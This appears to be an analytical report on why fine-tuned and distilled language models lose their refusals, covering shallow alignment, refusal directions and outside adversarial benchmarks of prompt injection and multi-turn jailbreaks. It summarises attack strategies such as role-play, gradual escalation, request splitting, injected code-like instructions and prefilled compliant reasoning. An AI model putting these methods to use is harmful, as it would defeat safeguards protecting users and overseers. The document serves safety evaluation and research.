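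Kini and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason harms its behaviour in six areas, but the summary chart behind that claim draws on models made by different methods. For privacy, the chart shows a steep decline in models that other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The R1-Distill models improved on privacy. They leaked personal details 49.7% of the time when earlier examples in the prompt encouraged disclosure, compared with 96.5% for the Instruct models.

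### Was "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)" really R1?

One widely quoted result from early 2025 may concern a different model from the one named in the paper's title. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) gave the same 1,260 prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini and to a model they call "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)". The DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers to 12% of the prompts (about 151) and o3-mini to 1.2% (about 15).

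R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the only 70-billion-parameter model in the R1 family is R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The study almost certainly tested this distilled Llama, so the 12% failure rate does not describe R1 itself.

The test found a tenfold gap between two finished models, but without the rate for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the same prompts, we can't tell how much of the student's 12% came from distillation. OpenAI can also filter requests before they reach o3-mini, which may have lowered that model's rate.

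### Which comparisons isolate distillation?

Few of the published comparisons use the student's actual parent as the baseline:

| Comparison | Is the baseline the parent? | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 70B | Yes | Effect of distillation on direct questions in Chinese |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 70B | Nearly (Llama 3.1 instead of 3.3) | Approximate effect of distillation under a prompt attack |
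| Li and colleagues, Qwen 14B and 32B | Apparently | Effect of distillation on pretrained checkpoints |
| Zhang and colleagues, the other five pairs | No | Ranking of finished models |
| Deniz and colleagues, Llama 8B | No | Ranking of finished models |
| Kini and colleagues, four pairs | No | Ranking of finished models |
| Arrieta and colleagues, 70B and o3-mini | No | Ranking of finished models |

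The rankings are still useful for choosing a model. A company that wants an 8-billion-parameter Llama for a public chatbot has good reason to prefer Meta's Instruct version to DeepSeek's distilled version, whichever company's training explains the difference.

The rankings are weak evidence that distillation destroys refusals. That claim rests mainly on the Llama 70B student's 58.6% ASR under one kind of attack. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and its student are public, so anyone with enough computing power could check the claim by giving both models the same requests, with and without jailbreaks, and judging only the final answers.

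## Why do refusals weaken when a model is retrained?

Retraining a chat model can weaken its refusals even when none of the new examples is harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had a judge model score the answers. The share of answers with the worst possible score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning received such answers more often than other requests.

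Some researchers suggested that retrained models might have forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against harmlessness, but they didn't test either idea. Later work has proposed more specific causes, and several could operate at once.

### Refusals may be only a few words deep

The best-known explanation is shallow alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The chat model's next-token probabilities also differed from those of its pretrained checkpoint far more at the start of a harmful answer than later on.

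The first words of a reply strongly affect the rest of it. The pretrained checkpoint of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The checkpoint had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal.

The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

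Suppose refusal training cuts the probability that a model begins a harmful answer from 80% to 1%, but leaves the probability that it continues one it has begun at 90%. The rate of harmful answers falls from 72% to 0.9%. If fine-tuning on harmless data later raises the probability of beginning a harmful answer to 25%, the rate rises to 22.5%, even though the probability of continuing is still 90%.

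To test the idea, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on harmless tasks, with and without a constraint on the opening tokens. The constraint multiplies the training update for each token by

weight = 2σ(β × ln(original probability / current probability)),

where σ is the function used earlier for reward models, and a larger β holds the model closer to its original behaviour. The weight starts at 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was originally, the weight is 0.02 with β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, but still 0.89 with β = 0.1, the setting for everything after the fifth. Training can therefore change the rest of the answer much more freely than the opening.

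The table shows attack success rates (ASR) on the same 330 requests. Before fine-tuning, they were 1.5% for Llama and 1.8% for Gemma.

| Harmless task | Llama 2 7B Chat, ordinary training | Llama 2 7B Chat, constrained opening | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

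The constraint prevented most of the damage to Llama. It reduced usefulness only slightly on the first two tasks, but lowered accuracy in mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. This is strong evidence for shallow alignment, because intervening on the supposed cause nearly eliminated the effect.

Gemma's refusals were just as formulaic, and its safety training had also changed mainly the opening tokens, yet harmless fine-tuning barely affected it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples did raise its ASR to 81.6%. Shallow alignment explains how refusals can disappear quickly, but not why the same harmless data weakens them much more in some models than in others.

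Later work supports the idea that a few tokens matter a great deal. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that refusals survive fine-tuning when the developer keeps the model's confidence steady on a small set of safety-related tokens and leaves the others largely unconstrained.

Researchers disagree about which harmless data weakens refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety data among the proposed causes, while *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that simple similarity doesn't explain the pattern. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) selected harmless examples by how strongly their training updates conflicted with safety. Examples with more conflict did more damage, but even the 100 with the least conflict pushed the attack success rate (ASR) above 52%. Carefully selecting harmless data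 may therefore reduce the loss of refusals without preventing it.

A model with shallow refusals seems to keep recognising harm after the first few words of its answer, even though it becomes less likely to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through an answer and reading the model's activations there. The later the marker came in a harmful answer, the more clearly the activations distinguished that answer from a harmless one.

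### A direction inside the model

Another explanation concerns how a model represents the decision to refuse. One can treat a model's activations at each layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In many chat models, requests the model refuses have a different average position from requests it answers. The refusal direction runs from the average for answered requests to the average for refused ones. The further a request moves the activations in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

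Retraining could weaken refusals in two ways. Harmful requests might no longer move the activations as far along the refusal direction, or the direction might shift, so that the later layers respond to a different one. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports both changes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a small set of related directions instead of one. The attack success rate rose as both changes grew. The paper argues that general forgetting alone can't explain the weakened refusals.

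However, that model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, which directly discourage refusal. The result doesn't establish that training a model to summarise conversations or solve equations would shift the same directions. The timing is also only a correlation, because any training that stops a model refusing will probably change the activations associated with refusal, whatever the cause.

The direction is less useful for explaining refusals in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for it in Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and two R1-Distill models. Interfering with the direction made all four more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems more closely tied to general ability.

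A reasoning model can also make its decision while it is thinking. To measure this, Yamaguchi and colleagues had each model write five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts, then five answers from each chain. The standard deviation of the compliance scores, which run from 0 to 1, shows how much the outcome varied:

| Model | Same prompt, any chain of thought | Same prompt and same chain of thought |
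|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the chain of thought fixed removed about half the variation in the R1-Distill models and nearly all of it in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers then took 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought, and traced when the outcome was settled. In the distilled Llama model, it was settled within the first few sentences, often in the first, while in gpt-oss-20b this happened gradually.

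The published openings of the distilled models' reasoning suggest that refusal depended on how the first sentence framed the request. The models nearly always refused when that sentence described the request as something a user had asked for, and usually complied when it treated the task as their own. The shallow decision to refuse or comply had moved from the first words of the answer to the first sentence of the reasoning.

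Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student trained to imitate a teacher's reasoning may learn how deliberation looks without gaining its full function. That would fit the contrast with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies. But the two models also differ in size and design, and the study didn't retrain any models, so it provides no direct evidence that retraining moves the refusal direction.

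### Stock refusals as outliers

Refusals may also be easy to lose in retraining because they are unlike everything else a model writes. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers to the harmless instructions, whereas half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to the harmful ones began with "I cannot provide information".

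They argue that a model learns a fixed refusal almost as it would learn an arbitrary string. In their experiments, models learned a fixed refusal about as fast as a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, within roughly 100 training steps. Both also required large changes to the model. The training update for a fixed refusal was eight times as large as the update for an answer that discussed the specific request.

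The main experiment tested whether the wording of safe answers affects how long they last. The researchers trained three pretrained checkpoints on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful instructions came with a fixed refusal, a chat model's usual answer, or an answer that explained why the request was harmful and responded accordingly. They then trained each model on 10,000 more harmless instructions and no safety data. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer before and after this step.

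| Pretrained checkpoint | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual answers | Explained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on explained answers were the safest at both stages, but part of that advantage came from starting safer. In Qwen, their harmful rate rose by 30 points, compared with 26 for models trained on fixed refusals. A fairer measure of forgetting is how much of the original rate of safe answers remains. Fixed refusals kept the smallest share in all three models (50%, 18% and 35%), while explained answers kept 58%, 33% and 61%.

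The pattern also held when the later training was on school mathematics. The Llama model's refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% if it had first been trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% if it had first been trained on explained answers. The two versions refused harmless requests at almost the same rate before the mathematics training, so the explained answers hadn't just made the model more cautious.

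But wording can't be the main cause of the loss, since every model in the table ended up giving harmful answers to more than half the requests. Wording made even less difference when Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on a Mistral chat model. The model's rate of harmful answers was below 0.2% after safety training, and harmless fine-tuning raised it to 75.4% with ordinary preference data and 71.3% with data chosen for natural answers.

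The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a model. If unusual refusals are easier to forget, safe answers with high perplexity under the original checkpoint should disappear faster. Within each group of models, the correlation was moderate, between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all models it was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Explained answers are also longer and more varied than fixed refusals, so the experiment can't show which of these properties helps.

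It also does not test whether refusals are forgotten because safety data is rare, since harmful requests made up 10% of the safety-training data in every version and only the answers changed.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which students learned from o1-mini's answers and did better with simple refusals alone. The difference may be that those students were chat models that already refused most harmful requests, and the researchers tested them straight after distillation. Short refusals could work well for preserving a behavior the model already has but poorly for teaching one that must survive further training.

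### Old behaviour under new safety reasoning

A model might also learn to reason about safety while keeping its earlier tendency to comply. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* with a version of deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach gpt-oss to reason about a safety policy. They generated answers with a separate reasoning model, removed the unsafe ones with a guard model, and trained a smaller chat model on the rest.

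They used seven teachers, six of them R1-Distill models and the other Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and six students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers while producing the training data, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. The table shows ASR on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, for three of the teachers and the five students with published rates from before training:

| Student (chat model) | Before | Taught by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Taught by R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Taught by QwQ-32B |
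|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.1% | 11.6% | 13.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1% | 26.5% | 18.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7% | 11.0% | 47.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.8% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.4% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 54.2% |

The small Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT fell from 24.9% to 8.9% with the 8B teacher but rose to 45.0% with the 70B teacher. (One caption calls the larger teacher "Qwen 70B", but DeepSeek released no such model, and the paper's list of teachers gives Llama 70B.) QwQ-32B made four of the five students less safe. The guard model had already filtered the training answers, so harmful examples are unlikely to be the main reason for the loss of safety.

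Qwen2.5 7B solved only 24.0% of GSM8K mathematics problems after learning from the 1.5B teacher, compared with 76.7% after learning from the 32B one. Some of the safety that students gained from small teachers may therefore reflect a loss of ability.

The students' failures were often inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced a harmful answer the first time got a safe one more than half the time. In one published example, a student's reasoning looked like its teacher's but applied the wrong rule. It checked a request about a fictional virus against a policy on harassment, found no violation, and complied.

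The researchers attribute such failures to the student's original model. Unsafe answers were closer to that model than safe ones, both in KL divergence from its probabilities and in internal activations. Picking the answer least similar to the original model out of eight cut the attack success rate by about 28% to 35% on average across three tests, while picking one at random made almost no difference. The same selection hardly helped with ordinary instruction tuning, so the pattern seems specific to models that have learned safety reasoning.

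This doesn't prove that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. A safe answer in the new style discusses policies, which the original model rarely did, while a compliant answer may look much the same before and after training. Safe answers would then be less similar to the original model's answers, whatever caused the unsafe ones. The original models were also chat models with their own refusal training, so their behaviour includes refusals as well as compliance.

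*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes a related idea called elasticity. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so further fine-tuning may quickly pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Elasticity would extend the explanation to chat models that don't write chains of thought.

### What the explanations predict

The explanations lead to different expectations for three kinds of derived model:

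| Explanation | Never trained to refuse | Fine-tuned on harmless data | Distilled from a safe teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow refusals | Usually complies, but refuses if its answer starts with a refusal | Loses refusals quickly as its openings change | Copies the teacher's openings and fails when a prompt changes them |
| Refusal direction | Has at most a weak link between recognising harm and refusing | Refuses less as harmful requests activate the direction less | Refuses only if training strengthens a direction in its own weights |
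| Outlier refusals | Has no refusal training to forget | Loses stock refusals sooner than explained ones | Keeps explained refusals longer if someone trains it again |
| Surviving behaviour | Tends to comply even after learning safety reasoning | Drifts back towards its parent | Reasons about safety but sometimes answers as its parent would |

All four explanations predict that a model that never had refusal training will comply often, so the poor results of R1-Distill models made from pretrained checkpoints can't show which explanation is right. The first-sentence effect is more informative because it suggests that the few refusals these models learned in distillation are shallow.

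The shallow alignment explanation has the best support for models fine-tuned on harmless data. It could also help explain why Budathoki and colleagues' student models lost more refusals when trained in chat format, since that training directly changes how a model begins its reply to a user. Gemma 1.1 remains an exception, possibly because fine-tuning left unchanged the small share of weights that refusals depend on, but nobody has shown this.

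Models distilled from the same safe teacher differ widely, and the idea that best fits these differences is that some of each model's earlier behaviour survives distillation. That can include safe behaviour, as R1-Distill-Llama-70B's refusals of direct questions suggest. The model often stopped refusing when given text that imitated a compliant chain of thought, which would be expected if its refusals depended on how it began its reasoning.

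## How do released models fare in independent adversarial tests?

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a derived model, came last in two of the most recent outside tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, found it the easiest model to hijack by indirect prompt injection and the easiest to break in a public contest. But when Cisco attacked eight open-weight models in long conversations a year earlier, Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), and it is also a derived model, trained using a larger teacher model.

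Independent testers attack released models but rarely compare them with the larger models they were derived from. Their results can help a company choose a model, but they are much weaker evidence of how pruning or distillation affected it.

### Indirect prompt injection

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the items private to keep them out of training data. Many of its attacks come from public contests, in which it pays people to break models without telling them which model they are attacking.

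iAfrica reports that attackers using indirect prompt injection compromised Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Of these four models, only Nemotron has a documented derivation. Its parent is the pretrained checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Super, and its first teacher was Nemotron 3 Ultra. No account of a parent or teacher was found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Google keeps Gemini's weights private, so the other three models serve only as comparisons.

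If every attack had the same independent chance of working, the earlier formula for repeated attempts would also run backwards. For a success rate R within 15 attacks, the rate for a single attack would be

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/15).

| Model | Weights | Compromised within 15 attacks | Single-attack rate, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% | 6.7% |
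| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% | 0.16% |

Nemotron's rate is about 110 times Argon's for a single attack and 41 times Argon's over 15 attacks. The 15-attack ratio understates the gap because Nemotron's rate over 15 attacks is 94.3%, already close to the maximum of 100%.

### From fifteen attacks to one

Real attacks aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to exploit than others. An earlier Gray Swan result shows how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model, a closed one from Anthropic, for one, ten and a hundred attempts:

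| Attempts | Measured | Expected from the one-attempt rate, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Applying the formula to the last measured figure alone gives a single-attack rate of 1.0%, about a fifth of the true rate.

The 17.4% for Nemotron is therefore best read as a minimum, the average single-attack rate if all scenarios are equally hard. If instead 94.3% of the scenarios fall to any attack and the rest to none, the single-attack rate is also 94.3%. The same reasoning gives a range of 6.7% to 64.7% for Kimi and 0.16% to 2.3% for Argon. Nemotron's and Kimi's ranges overlap, so their 15-attack rates don't show which of them fails more often on the first attack. Argon's range is entirely below both, so it is safer than either.

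Those limits don't hold if attackers learn from failure, as people do. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

Skill also varies between attackers. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Once somebody has found an attack that works, the next attempt is much more likely to work.

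In that contest, single attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest to attack of 24 ranked models, and 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest. The 11.4% is below the benchmark's minimum of 17.4%, but the two results are compatible because contestants include beginners, whereas the benchmark uses attacks taken from contests, presumably the more successful ones.

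Gray Swan's earlier benchmark results are harder to compare with those from December. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and computer use. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan now calls its test version 2.0, so Nemotron may have faced different attacks.

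### Who helped to build the tracker?

Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks for the tracker. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. An Nvidia model came last, so favouritism towards Nvidia is unlikely to explain the results. However, Gray Swan has its own version of that model to promote, called Cygnet, and has a prompt-injection result for it too.

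Another tie could affect the ranking more. After a contest in 2025, Gray Swan gave the full set of attacks to the AI companies that co-sponsored it, so that they could test their next models. Those companies can use the data to prepare for similar attacks, which gives them an advantage over companies that don't have it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, several leading AI companies were also partners in the research on Gray Swan's later prompt-injection competition, along with the US and British governments' AI testing bodies. These partnerships are a sensible way to improve security, but they also mean that a low ASR on Gray Swan's tests may partly measure familiarity with its attacks.

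### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Testers measure refusals of harmful requests separately from resistance to injected instructions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, a combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index includes four existing public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis wrote to test whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques.

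Scale AI's *FORTRESS* tests whether models answer harmful requests and whether they refuse harmless ones. It includes more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, written by experts, about weapons of mass destruction, political violence and crime. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a related subject. For instance, a request for help hiding criminal money might be paired with a question about how banks detect money laundering. Several judge models score the answers using a checklist written for each prompt.

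Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives refusals more weight. In its simplest form, a score of this kind is

score = w × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (harmless requests answered),

with w greater than one half. The choice of w can decide the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% and answers all the harmless ones. With equal weights, B wins by 90 to 82.5. With an invented weight of 0.75 on refusals, A wins by 88.75 to 85. A bank that mostly fears an embarrassing answer might prefer A, and a library might prefer B, so both would do better to look at the two rates than at the total.

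Artificial Analysis limited the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as political bias, and deferred malicious tool calls to a future version. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can resist a planted instruction.

Artificial Analysis ran open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters, but tested closed models through their developers' services. It wanted to imitate what a motivated person could do with each one. That is the right comparison for anyone worried about misuse, since such a person can switch off an open-weight model's filters and can't switch off Google's. It is a poor comparison of the models themselves. Imagine two models with identical weights that refuse 85% of harmful requests. If one sits behind a filter that catches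 80% of what gets through, the service as a whole blocks

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 97%.

The other model would score 85%, although its training was no worse.

Nvidia also had a part in this project, working with Microsoft and Artificial Analysis on the taxonomy of risks that accompanies the index. The companies supporting the launch include Cisco, Gray Swan, Scale AI, AI21 and CrowdStrike. The last three adapt Nemotron models, and FORTRESS also comes from Scale AI. Industry partners helped decide which harms the first version should count, and companies may well find it easier to agree on harms that their own models already handle. These ties don't change how a model answers a prompt.

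### Single messages and long conversations

Cisco's November 2025 test covers older models, but it reports single-turn and multi-turn attacks separately, showing differences that a combined score can hide. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each of eight open-weight models 1,024 single-turn attacks picked from Cisco's private collection. They then ran multi-turn attacks, typically of five to ten turns, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo read each reply and wrote the next message. The multi-turn attacks covered 96 harmful goals and used five strategies, including role-play, gradual escalation, and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts.

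| Model | Derivation | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Distilled from a larger, unnamed teacher | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not documented | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Comparison only | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4 | Comparison only | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Comparison only | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Teacher of smaller Qwen3 models | 12.7% | 86.2% |
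| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Parent of R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama-Nemotron Super | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Comparison only | 22.0% | 92.8% |

The average attack success rate was 13.1% for single messages and 64.2% for conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Success depended much more on the model than on the attack strategy. The five strategies worked 89% to 95% of the time against Mistral Large 2 and 20% to 33% of the time against Gemma.

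Gemma's result shows that a distilled model can do comparatively well. Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety. They may be right, but Gemma ranked only fifth of the eight models on single messages, and its small size could also explain its result. It has one billion parameters, by far the fewest in the table, and a model that small may lose track of a long conversation or write instructions too poor to count as harmful. Cisco didn't report a test of usefulness alongside the attacks, so its figures don't show whether Gemma was cautious or incapable. Chang and colleagues suggest comparing different sizes from the same family in future.

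Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct are ancestors of the derived models discussed earlier, so their rates help show how much of those models' weakness could be inherited. Attacks succeeded in 87% of Cisco's conversations with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the parent of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so distillation could hardly have made the rate much worse. A rate of 90% for the distilled model, for example, would be only three percentage points above its parent's. Similarly, a smaller Qwen3 model that faithfully copied its teacher, Qwen3-32B, would also usually fail in long conversations.

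### How far can Cisco's rates be trusted?

Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, both to run the attack conversations and to judge whether they succeeded. A stronger attacker would probably have succeeded more often, while a stronger judge could have raised or lowered the measured success rates. Because one model did both jobs, an error in interpreting a harmful goal could affect both the attack and the judgment. Cisco warns that its results may include false positives and false negatives and may not be exactly repeatable.

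Judge errors matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Then gpt-oss-20b's measured single-turn ASR of 6.4% would mean a true rate of about 1.6%, and its measured multi-turn ASR of 39.7% would mean a true rate of about 41%. The true multi-turn rate would be about 25 times the single-turn rate, compared with about six times in the published figures.

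In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, reported in its model card, gpt-oss-20b resisted 96.0% to 98.2% of the time, an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8% to 4.0%. Chang and colleagues call this roughly consistent with their findings. It is fairly close to their single-turn rate, but OpenAI's test doesn't cover multi-turn conversations, where they found a much higher ASR.

The number of conversations per model is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 "across all models", but testing five strategies for each of 96 goals takes 480 conversations, so they presumably mean 499 per model. That would give a margin of error of about four points. The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different prompts, and only the multi-turn attacker could adapt, so the gap between the two columns isn't purely an effect of the extra turns.

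Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. It ran the tests with its own security product, AI Validation, and the paper recommends that companies buy the kind of protection Cisco sells. Cisco also belongs to an alliance with Nvidia, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. None of the eight models was Nvidia's, so that connection matters more for the leaderboard that followed.

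Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley introduced this leaderboard as an ongoing version of the tests. Its score gives equal weight to the shares of single-turn and multi-turn attacks that a model resists. That formula would give Gemma 3 1B a score of 79 ("good" on Cisco's scale) and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct a score of 48 ("poor") on the 2025 figures. Cisco adds no protection to any model, but it reaches some of them through cloud companies whose filters it can't turn off, and it warns that these filters may have affected the results.

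### Open and closed models

Gray Swan's tracker suggests that open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Kolter thinks this matters most for companies that run a downloaded model themselves and rely on its built-in safety training. The pattern is real, but closed models vary enormously in how easy they are to manipulate.

Cisco ran its two kinds of attack on 15 closed models in 2026. Multi-turn ASR ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%, which overlaps with almost the whole range for the open-weight models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives rates for several of them:

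| Closed model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning (xAI) | 34.1% | 88.3% |

Nova Micro did worse against single messages than against conversations, so conversation isn't always the stronger attack. The 15 models faced 1,456 conversations in total, or about 97 each. Claude and GPT-5.4 therefore differ by roughly eight conversations, which could be chance, but the gap between either of them and Grok is too large to be chance.

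The same model can give very different results depending on its settings. When Cisco switched on Grok's reasoning mode, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A tester who left reasoning on for one model and off for another could therefore find a gap of about 45 points between two models with the same safety training.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, found an even wider spread in universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a category. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four closed models. Across all its testing, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 each on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. Since all four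 models are closed, closed weights can't explain the difference. The developers' safety work, inside the model or around it, must account for most of it.

Google's results also show that a developer's ranking can change quickly. In the prompt-injection competition with 13 models, Gray Swan found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the least vulnerable, at 0.5%. By December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker. The two tests differ, but that is unlikely to be the only reason Google moved from last place to first.

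Open-weight models look much better in other tests. In August 2026, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from specialist teachers, scored 94.65 on the security index in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 scored 94.68. F5, like Cisco, sells security products. At about the same time, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's published prompt-injection comparison. The F5 and Gray Swan tests probably measure different weaknesses, so Ultra's F5 score doesn't show that it resists prompt injection almost as well as Claude Opus 5.

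The cloud company Ubicloud compared three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8, which did better on standard tests and much better against an automated attacker that adapted its approach. Ubicloud found that the open-weight models often wrote the forbidden material in their chains of thought and then refused in the visible answer. Standard tests can therefore overstate the safety of these models, because a judge that reads only the answer counts such a response as a success for the model. The chain of thought matters more with open-weight models because anyone who runs the weights can read all of it, whereas the developer of a closed model can hide it.

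### Does a low rank mean that derivation did the damage?

The initial distillation can't have destroyed Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's resistance to prompt injection, because Nvidia carried it out between two pretrained checkpoints before either had been trained to resist anything. At most, it could have produced weights that were harder to make safe later, but nobody has published evidence of that. The later stages are more likely causes. Nvidia documents a specialist teacher for injection resistance in Nemotron 3 Ultra but not in Super VL.

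Kimi K3.1 Pro also did badly, though it has no documented derivation of this kind. Outsiders can run both Kimi and Nemotron without a company's filters, and neither Google nor Anthropic trained either model.

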